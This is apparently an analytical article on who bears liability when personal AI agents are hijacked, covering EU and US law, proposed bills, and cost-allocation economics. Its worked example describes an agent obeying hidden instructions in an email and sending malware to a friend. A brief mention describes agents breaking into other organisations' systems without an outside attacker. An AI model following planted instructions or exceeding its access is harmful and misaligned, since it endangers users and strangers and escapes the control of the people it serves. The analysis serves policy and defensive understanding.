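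The injured person's own carelessness can reduce or cancel the compensation. For someone who runs their own agent, the obvious example is failing to install an available security update. It is less clear whether granting an overly broad permission counts as carelessness. Matt Robb chose "allow always" for a message containing his address, which Engadget calls "exactly the kind of mistake that's easy to make when using an agent". A court may see such an easy mistake as a foreseeable use that the provider should have designed for.

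The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. Once an injured person has shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its logs. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage.

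### Which losses the directive covers

The directive's greatest weakness for users of personal agents is that it doesn't allow claims for financial loss or a breach of privacy alone, even though thieves mostly want money and private data. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

| What a hijacked agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
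|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes photos that the user can restore for free | There may be no financial loss to compensate |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer uses them for work |
| Installs malware that ruins a private laptop | Probably, as damage to property |
| Pays $3,000 to a thief | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
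| Sends private email to a stranger | Not by itself |

Someone whose email leaked may have a claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, if the company that handled the data failed to secure it properly. If money was stolen, the bank's refund duties will usually matter more than product liability.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw, a free program backed by a non-profit foundation, probably qualifies. If a company builds OpenClaw into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the whole product, including those in OpenClaw's code, but the volunteers who wrote that code are not.

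### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires makers to secure their products before anyone is harmed. Public authorities enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act can also help an injured person in court, because under the Product Liability Directive a product is presumed defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage that occurred.

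Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second report. The maker must also tell affected users.

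These duties apply only after a real attack. A demonstration, such as Manifold Security's attack on Claude for Chrome, would not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. If a criminal used planted text to make an agent steal email, the maker would probably have to report the attack, but might argue that a language model's general tendency to follow instructions isn't a flaw in one product.

The design and update duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027 and to older ones that the maker substantially modifies after that date. Products will need secure default settings and protection for stored data, such as encryption. Makers will have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years, and install them automatically by default where suitable. A commercial agent with OpenClaw 2.0's defaults, which leave the sandbox off and secrets unencrypted, would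 have difficulty meeting these requirements. Browsers and general-purpose assistants for smart homes are on a list of "important" products that face stricter checks, so browser agents such as Comet may face them too.

Hosted agents fall partly within the Act. It covers software that people install and any remote processing by the maker that the software needs to work. A dot's cloud computer could count as part of the ChatGPT app on the user's phone. A service that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act, though the EU's separate NIS2 Directive covers many cloud companies. The maker's legal duties for the same cloud computer could therefore depend on how people reach it.

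Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the Act, but organisations that support such software for commercial use can be "stewards" with lighter duties. OpenClaw's foundation may be one. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that they help develop the software, but they don't face fines.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place for companies to send incident reports under several EU laws. It would simplify the paperwork but would not change either of the Act's two starting dates.

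### Who can be liable under American law?

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents, so courts have to apply older rules. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that software has no legal personhood. A court therefore can't order an agent to pay damages and has to find a responsible person or company.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. Dickinson Wright warns that companies therefore can't disown what their software does. The same rule could make individuals responsible for what their personal agents do. After a hijacking, though, the user can argue, as in a dispute with a bank, that the attacker controlled the tool.

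A provider can also be an agent in the legal sense, even though its software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court allowed a job applicant's discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, whose AI tool screened applicants, acted as the employers' agent. The theory may not apply easily to a hijacking, because the provider's customer did not want the harmful act.

Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If a hijacked agent orders a phone for a thief, the shop can point to the user's account and sign-in. Neither law clearly settles whether the order is the user's or the thief's, and the card company's refund rules may decide who initially bears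 the loss.

Negligence is the most natural claim against a provider. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists what it generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Each can be difficult to prove after a hijacking:

- **Duty.** A provider clearly has some responsibility to its own customer. It is less certain what it owes to everyone the customer's agent can email.
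- **Precautions.** Every current agent can fall for planted text, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the provider was careless.
- **Injury.** Many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, with some exceptions.
- **Cause.** The provider will blame the criminal. This is less convincing if the provider had publicly warned of the same kind of attack.

The precautions that courts expect may also change. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, cited in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), warns that care considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards become settled. If most providers start asking for approval before an agent sends a file to a new contact, a provider that doesn't will be easier to sue.

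Product liability claims focus on a product's design and warnings. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed such claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go forward. The companies in that case agreed to a settlement in January 2026, so it gives little guidance on how a trial would end. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative existed. A plaintiff can more easily offer an enforced limit on what an agent can send as that alternative than a model that never obeys planted text.

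Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted on its own. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. A provider can still argue that a criminal caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the user was partly at fault.

Hacking laws are a poor fit because they usually require intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. A provider that did not know what a hijacked agent was doing would rarely have the required intent. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. That case concerns agents that broke into other organisations' systems without an outside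 attacker, but it may show how such a law applies to a company whose software acted without its instructions.

A provider can have the intent if it deliberately sends its agent into a service whose operator objects. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from signing in to customers' Amazon accounts, although the customers, unlike Amazon, had agreed to it. The case had reached an appeals court by June. Because the agent did what its users wanted, the case offers little guidance on who pays after a hijacking, whatever the outcome.

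The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against a company that exaggerates its product's security or protects customers' data poorly. But customers can't sue under the federal law the commission enforces.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act and other bills

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced the bill, while Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, described an announcement. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if the bill passed.

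MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises three main provisions:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards against hacking, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.
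- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

The summary contains no rule specifically for hijacked agents, but the provision for developers could cover them. That provision depends on what the developer knew about the agent's abilities and which safeguards it built, regardless of who gave the agent its orders. If planted text made an agent break into a friend's computer, the developer's defences against such text could be the main issue. The provision probably wouldn't cover an agent that only paid a false invoice, since paying an invoice isn't hacking.

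The provision for operators raises a problem, because software can't be reckless in the ordinary legal sense of knowingly ignoring a serious risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an article in which Hawley explained the idea differently, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, someone who left OpenClaw's control panel open to the internet after several warnings might be liable. A Muse user who connected a mailbox and approved the default settings would be much less likely to be.

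Other proposals would give injured people clearer rights to sue. The AI LEAD Act, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. According to the committee's summary, the grounds for suing would include defective design and failure to warn, two of the claims a victim of a hijacked agent would be most likely to make. The act would also end the dispute over whether AI is a product. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

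Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he introduced on 21 July as S. 5051, focuses on what an agent's supplier owes its user, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An earlier draft included a duty of loyalty to the user and strict limits on the use of their data, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that the draft also provided for a public register of agent suppliers with certified privacy and security protections.

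### When a hijacked agent sends malware to a friend

Dana has a hosted agent that can read and send her email. A stranger emails her a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, sending an infected file from her address to her friend Luis. Luis trusts Dana and opens it. The malware destroys his family photos and damages his laptop, which costs $900 to repair. It also copies his banking password, which a thief uses to take $4,000.

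Luis's bank may have to refund the $4,000. For his other losses, he could consider claims against several people and companies. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Rogue*, a British commentary on AI incidents, recommends finding out who had control, what safeguards existed and whether the harm was foreseeable. In the United States, his main options would be as follows.

| Whom Luis could sue | What he would have to prove | Main obstacle |
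|---|---|---|
| The attacker | That this person deliberately sent the malware | Finding them, and finding money to pay him |
| Dana | That she was careless, and that her carelessness led to the attack | Using an ordinary agent with its normal settings may not be careless |
| The provider, for negligence | That it owed him a duty and left out a reasonable precaution that would have stopped the email | Duty and cause are both uncertain |
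| The provider, for a defective product | That the agent is a product, and that its design or warnings were defective | Courts disagree about software |
| The developer of the model, if it is another company | That the model itself was defective or carelessly made | The provider chose what the model could do |

If Luis sues the attacker under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, he might not have the $5,000 in losses that the Act requires. The Act mainly counts the cost of responding to an attack and restoring the system, so the stolen $4,000 may not count. He could still sue under state law.

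Luis's case against Dana depends on her conduct. If she had turned on an "always allow" setting for attachments after a clear warning, or had ignored strange messages in her sent folder for a week, he could argue that a reasonable person would have acted differently. If the attack happened within a minute of the stranger's email and she had no warning, he would have little basis for that argument. He can't prove she was careless just by showing that the message came from her account.

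Unlike Dana, Luis never accepted the provider's terms, so the $100 cap and arbitration clause generally don't apply to his claim against the provider. He can ask a court to make the provider hand over the agent's logs, and use them to show that the agent sent a program file to someone without asking Dana. He should then explain how an approval screen or a malware scan would have stopped it. The laptop is ordinary property, but courts disagree about whether lost photos count as property damage, which could limit his claim.

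If Luis lived in the EU and the agent came under the new directive, he could claim from the provider without proving that it had been careless. The directive protects anyone the product injures, including people who never used it. He could seek compensation for the laptop and the photos, but probably not for the stolen money. Dana's mistakes wouldn't reduce what the provider owed him, but his own could, for example if he ignored his computer's warning that the file was dangerous.

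If Dana had run OpenClaw on her own computer, Luis might have nobody but her to sue. The directive probably doesn't cover OpenClaw itself. The company that supplied the model sells it commercially, but Luis would have to show that the model was defective. The company could reply that Dana had given the model access to her mail without a sandbox or an approval step. Keith reports that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model, which would be a further obstacle if Dana had downloaded a version that strangers had altered.

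## Who should carry the burden of keeping agents secure?

Dana may have had no practical way to stop the attack. Whether Luis should still have to seek compensation from her depends on what it means to be responsible for an agent, and people who argue about this often mean different things by "responsible."

### Three burdens

One burden is the security work of testing the model, limiting the agent's permissions, installing updates and checking what the agent has done. Another is covering losses from stolen money, ruined files and recovery time. A third is answering to the people harmed by explaining what happened, handing over the evidence and facing their claims.

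The same party does not have to carry all three. When a thief uses a stolen credit card, the card company looks for signs of fraud, the shop often pays for the loss, and the cardholder loses little or nothing.

Some contracts assign losses involving agents to a party that can't prevent them. Under Citi's terms, the customer pays if a login leaks from an agent, but the customer can't inspect how the agent's provider stores the login. OpenAI expects the owner of a dot to monitor it, though OpenAI holds most of the records.

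### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply, pay for it. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the loss, and nobody else wastes effort on the same job.

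Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this into a test for strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they were not careless. A court asks who was in the best position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court does not have to work out which precautions were worth taking.

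The provider should usually carry the burden of securing a hosted agent, because it can see attacks on all its customers, knows its own test results, and can protect everyone with one change to its software. But the user knows best whether the agent needs access to a bank account.

### What happens when the protector doesn't pay

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. His main example was cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less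 fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

The comparison doesn't prove that liability made the difference, because the countries may have differed in other ways that affected fraud. Banks also controlled the cash machines, whereas an agent's security depends on several companies and its user. Still, the same thing could happen with agents, because a provider whose terms limit its liability to $100 has little financial reason to prevent a $2,000 theft.

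Competition might give a provider another reason to secure its agent, if customers chose the safest one. Anderson doubted that buyers could do this, and explained why with an example from economics. In a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which are which, buyers will offer about $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars stay on the market. A provider that spends more on security faces the same difficulty if its customers can't see the improvement.

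Anderson added that software companies gain so much from reaching a market early that it can be rational to release a product and fix it later. But providers also have reputations to protect, and Meta delayed Muse by several months to make it more secure.

Governments have also tried to shift the work towards software makers. In 2023, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published "secure by design" advice, which urged makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. The American national cybersecurity strategy of the same year proposed a law to make companies liable for insecure software. In May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, listed secure by design among the proven principles to apply to agents. Ignoring such advice is not in itself illegal, but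 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make some of the same ideas compulsory from December 2027.

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of a hosted agent's users each year suffer a takeover that costs $2,000, an average loss of $20 per user. If the provider spent $5 per user on protection that cut the risk to 0.4%, the average loss would fall by $12, to $8.

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a user could get equal protection by spending three hours a year checking the agent's work. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $45. The user could also spend ten minutes, worth $2.50, disconnecting accounts the agent doesn't need, which would halve whatever risk there is.

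| Who acts | Cost of protection per user | Average loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| The provider | $5 | $8 | $13 |
| The user, for three hours | $45 | $8 | $53 |
| The user, for ten minutes | $2.50 | $10 | $12.50 |
| The provider, and the user for ten minutes | $7.50 | $4 | $11.50 |

The three hours of checking cost far more than they save, even if the provider does nothing. The total cost is lowest when the provider improves the software and the user disconnects a few accounts, so each is the least-cost avoider for a different task.

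Whether the provider should spend $5 or the user should spend three hours depends on the numbers. This table changes one number at a time and leaves out the ten-minute task.

| What changes | When the result changes |
|---|---|
| The user's checking takes less time | Under 48 minutes it would be worth doing if the provider did nothing. Under 20 minutes it costs less than the provider's protection |
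| The provider's protection costs more | Above $12 per user, it costs more than it saves |
| The typical loss is smaller | Below about $833, the provider's protection costs more than it saves |
| The original risk is lower, and the provider still removes 60% of it | Below about 0.42% a year, the provider's protection costs more than it saves |
| Users have to install the provider's protection themselves | If fewer than about 42% install it, it costs more than it saves |

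Nobody knows the real yearly risk, so a confident claim that providers should pay for a particular safeguard may be badly wrong.

The size of the provider also matters. If the protection costs $5 million a year regardless of how many people use the agent, a company with fewer than about 417,000 users would spend more than $12 a year per user. Such a company might do better to buy protection from a larger one or not let its agent move money.

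Even when the protection is worth its cost, the provider may have no financial reason to buy it. If the provider's terms limit each claim to $100, spending $5 per user saves it only 60 cents per user. The spending would pay for itself only if the provider had to cover at least $833 of each $2,000 loss. If a law made the provider cover the whole loss, the same $5 would save it $12.

### The case for leaving the burden with users

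Users choose what to connect to the agent, and they benefit from its work. Someone who connects a brokerage account takes a risk that a more cautious customer avoids. If the provider compensates everyone, the cautious customer helps pay for that risk through the subscription price.

This argument is good when the user had a clear choice, such as raising a payment limit after a plain warning, but weaker when the user couldn't tell what they were allowing, as Jason Aten says happened with his text messages. The provider decides which permissions to offer, how to explain them and what the default settings are. It also profits when people connect more accounts, because the agent becomes more useful. If some connections are much riskier than others, the provider can charge more for them, so that cautious customers don't have to pay for the added risk.

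The user's benefit doesn't justify harm to someone like Luis, who got nothing from Dana's agent. Anderson reports an argument by the economist Hal Varian about attacks that flood a website with traffic from other people's hijacked computers. People might happily spend $100 to protect themselves, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using their computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian wanted the cost to fall on the operators of the networks that the traffic came from, because they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. A provider has similar power over what its agents send to other people.

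#### Would full compensation make users careless?

People take less care when someone else pays for the consequences, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the worked example, a user who is guaranteed full compensation gains no money by spending ten minutes disconnecting accounts. Making users pay the first $50 of a loss would add little incentive. Once the provider has cut the annual risk to 0.4%, spending the ten minutes reduces it to 0.2%, which saves the user an average of 10 cents a year.

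Ten minutes of work would be worthwhile for the user only if they bore at least $1,250 of each loss. The provider would then bear at most $750, less than the $833 that would make buying its own protection worthwhile. With these numbers, no fixed split of the loss gives both a reason to act.

A conditional rule could give both providers and users a good financial reason to keep agents secure. The provider would pay the full loss unless the user had skipped a short, clearly described step, such as reviewing the list of connected accounts once a year. The step would have to be easy, or providers could write long lists of duties and use them to reject most claims.

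Moral hazard is also limited because compensation can't give back a weekend spent recovering accounts or make a leaked message private again. People who bear the loss take more care only if they can recognise the danger, which few of Anthropic's paid testers did. Building the account review into the agent's setup would probably work better than making users pay for losses.

A user who regrets a purchase could also falsely claim that someone hijacked the agent. This gives the provider another reason to keep good logs, which it would need to tell false claims from real ones. But investigating claims costs money that the example leaves out.

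#### Would strict liability raise prices?

Making providers pay for every takeover would probably leave most users of paid agents better off. A provider would spend $5 per user on protection and expect to pay another $8 in compensation, so its price might rise by about $13 a year, but users would no longer bear an average loss of $20. They would see the $13 on a bill, though, and might never have noticed the $20 risk. The answer is less clear for free agents, because a provider that can't raise the price might remove useful connections or limit them to subscribers.

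The Federalist Society, an American group of conservative and libertarian lawyers, has published an essay warning that fear of liability can lead companies to spend too much on safety and pass the cost to consumers. A provider that paid only for actual losses would have no reason to spend $15 to prevent $12 in losses. But it might overspend if courts awarded more than the harm caused, or if a single verdict against it could ruin it.

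Strict liability would also make providers pay for some attacks they could not realistically have prevented. In Anderson's example, a program has a million bugs. In a year, an attacker with 1,000 hours for testing finds one bug, and a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is still only 10%. Someone will bear the loss from the attacks that the defender misses, and a provider can spread it over a million customers, while one victim has to absorb all of it. This is a reason to charge the provider, even though it may seem unfair. Anderson also points out that a single fix can sometimes remove many bugs. A payment limit on an agent similarly protects against many attacks that nobody has found yet.

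#### What about open-source and self-run agents?

Volunteers who give software away have no subscription income to pay claims with. If they were strictly liable for every copy of OpenClaw, many would stop publishing, and users would lose an agent they can inspect, change and keep on their own machines. This prediction is plausible but untested.

The EU's exemption for non-commercial free software protects volunteer developers but can leave victims with nobody able to compensate them. A legislature could reduce this problem by placing duties on companies that make money from open-source agents, such as those that sell pre-installed copies.

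OpenClaw's developers also can't control a copy on someone else's computer. They don't know whether the owner has installed an update, shared the password or opened the control panel to the internet. In the example, their protection would be worth its cost only if at least 42% of users installed it. This is a strong reason not to make them pay for every loss, but a weaker reason to excuse them from all security work. They choose how the software behaves when first installed, so they could turn the sandbox on by default and reject one-letter passwords without knowing anything about the user's computer.

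### Does "shared responsibility" assign anyone a duty?

Official and industry guidance often calls security a shared responsibility instead of assigning it to either providers or users. Both do affect the risk, but calling the responsibility shared helps a victim only if someone can later show that a particular party failed to do its share.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) divides responsibility among model developers, deployers (the companies that supply agents to users), makers of tools, outside services such as shops, and users. It recommends that guidance to each of them cover the parts they directly control, which fits the idea of the least-cost avoider.

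But the brief requires very little of anyone. Deployers "can draw on" established controls such as sandboxes and restricted permissions, and should keep audit logs "where appropriate". A company could do none of this and claim that it wasn't appropriate. The entry for tool makers explains who they are but gives them no responsibilities. Users decide what the agent is for and what it may access, and the possible damage, according to the brief, grows with the permissions they grant. The brief says users should have the knowledge to manage this safely, but it doesn't make any particular company responsible for teaching them.

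The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people may approve requests without reading them, which gives only an illusion of oversight. It also favours limits that planted text can't override. A regulator could turn several of the brief's suggestions into rules by replacing "can" with "must" and listing the situations in which they apply. The brief is a useful description of good practice, but it isn't binding, and the companies behind it would have to pay more if it were.

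The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance is more specific. It makes more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). An inspector could check some of them quite easily.

| Recommendation | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Keep comprehensive logs by default | Install the agent and see whether it records its actions |
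| Isolate agents so that they cannot write to the logs | Try to make the agent change an entry |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Attempt such an action, once someone has listed which ones count |
| Use credentials that expire when the job is complete | See whether a credential still works afterwards |
| Validate all inputs robustly | Hard to check without a standard for "robust" |
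| Assign responsibility for errors | Look for a named person, though this doesn't show whether the right person has the job |

The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent itself, to decide when the agent needs human approval, and an inspector could test this duty too.

However, the guidance is non-binding and written for governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It tells organisations to define legal accountability and decide who owns the risk, but doesn't say who should pay when an agent harms a customer or a stranger. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. A consumer agent that reads private email and pays bills goes against that advice, so its provider can't adopt the recommendations and then claim that governments consider the product safe.

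### What banks could do

Banks can prevent some losses that neither the user nor the provider can easily stop. They see where the money is going, and they can hold a payment to a new account even after an attacker has completely taken over the agent.

In a statement quoted by The Blaze, David Sacks urged banks to support agents that act at their users' direction, and cited American Express's limited, revocable connection with Muse as an example. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that he considers read-only access a reasonable option for banks that want limits. He called full access with the user's own login "a different risk category" that banks should approach carefully.

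His proposal divides the work sensibly between the user and the bank. A separate connection lets the bank apply limits and keep records that a shared password rules out. The user decides how much to allow, and the bank enforces the decision with software that planted text can't influence.

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in October that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for customers and the bank. But JPMorgan already lets customers share data through approved services, so its main disagreement with Sacks is over whether agents should eventually move money. Read-only access would prevent direct theft through the connection, but a hijacked agent could still send the customer's transaction history to a stranger.

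Customers must also be able to withdraw an agent's permission in practice. National Law Review advises banks that if customers can do this only by notifying the bank, the bank must be able to act on the notice. It suggests that staff record the agent's name and provider, and that the bank be able to replace the login and reset registered devices on request. A regulator could test this by asking a bank to cut off an agent and timing how long it takes.

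Banks also need to recognise agents. *Agentic AI and Open Finance* (2026), from the financial data-sharing industry body FDX, lists tracing where data goes among the capabilities banks need as agents gain access. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which National Law Review describes as a signal that a personal agent is acting for a customer. It could help a bank apply the right limits to agents that identify themselves, but a thief with a stolen password would have no reason to send the signal.

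Someone has to pay for these connections. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have required banks to share account data, without charge, with services their customers authorised. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the April 2026 deadline for the largest banks passed without effect. The CFPB is now revising the rule, and whether banks may charge fees is one of the open issues. Fees would give banks a reason to build good connections, though customers would probably end up paying the fees.

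Sacks's statement, as reported, doesn't cover who should bear the loss if an attacker uses an approved connection. Anderson's cash machine example suggests that a bank would have less reason to make the connection safe if it could charge every such loss to its customers. But the bank could fairly object to paying for the poor security of a provider it never chose. The European rule for licensed payment companies could work for agents too. Under that rule, the bank refunds the customer first and claims the money back afterwards. The bank and the provider, which have the records and the lawyers, would then argue over who was at fault.

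### Four remedies compared

A legislature that wanted to change the present rules would have several tools, and they act on different burdens.

| Remedy | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the user's loss | Make the provider or bank pay everything above a small amount | Gives users little financial reason to take care, and can't undo a leak of private data |
| Minimum defaults | Make providers ship agents with certain protections switched on | The list can become outdated, and users can switch protections off |
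| Insurance | Spread the cost of takeovers over many people | One attack could produce a huge number of claims at once |
| Separate rules for hosted and self-run agents | Give more duties to whoever controls the system | Some products are partly both |

A cap would help most with stolen money, where the law already limits many consumers' losses and the main uncertainty is whether a hijacked agent's payment qualifies. A legislature could state that it does. In the worked example, a $50 cap leaves the provider or bank with $1,950 of each loss, which is enough to make the $5 protection worthwhile for the provider if it has to pay. If the bank pays and can't recover the money from the provider, the provider has no more reason to act than before.

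Minimum defaults take effect before anyone suffers a loss, so they are better suited to protecting private data. They might include approval before the agent sends a file to someone new, a payment limit enforced by the software, and logs that the user can download. These take users almost no time, so Herley's objection to security advice doesn't apply. They would also help people such as Luis, who never see the agent's settings.

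Insurance is attractive because insurers could charge careless providers more, which would give those providers a reason to improve. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and there are hardly any for personal agents. Anderson and Moore, in a survey of security economics, identify poor measurement as an obstacle to managing security risks. Many agents may also be taken over at once. If an insurer covered one million users, each with a 0.4% yearly risk of a takeover, it would expect 4,000 claims a year, or $8 million. If a single planted instruction worked against 10% of those users in one night, it would face 100,000 claims worth $200 million, as much as it expected to pay over 25 years. Insurers might respond by excluding such events from their cover.

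Separate rules for hosted and self-run agents would reflect who controls each kind. The provider of a hosted agent could do most of the security work and pay most of the losses from a takeover. The user would pay a small share, or a larger one if they had skipped a clearly described step. The provider would also be responsible for harm to outsiders, since it has the logs and can change what its agents send. Users would remain responsible for harm they caused deliberately or by ignoring a plain warning.

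People who run their own agents would have to accept more of the burden. They would install updates, keep the control panel private and usually bear their own losses, except for payments that the bank has to refund. The project's developers would have to provide safe defaults and warn promptly about flaws, but they would not have to pay compensation for every takeover. This is harsh on a beginner who set up an agent by following an online video, and it leaves outsiders who are harmed to seek compensation from a user who may have no money. Home insurance that covered such claims would help, if insurers were willing to offer it.

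The division between hosted and self-run agents would need to depend on who controls each part, not on the product's label. If a company rents out a preinstalled copy of OpenClaw and manages its updates, it should have a provider's duties for the installation, even though it didn't write the software. If the customer then adds a skill from a stranger and the company has no way to block it, the customer has taken on that part of the risk. If a dot controls its owner's PC, OpenAI could be responsible for what the dot does there but not for malware already on the machine.
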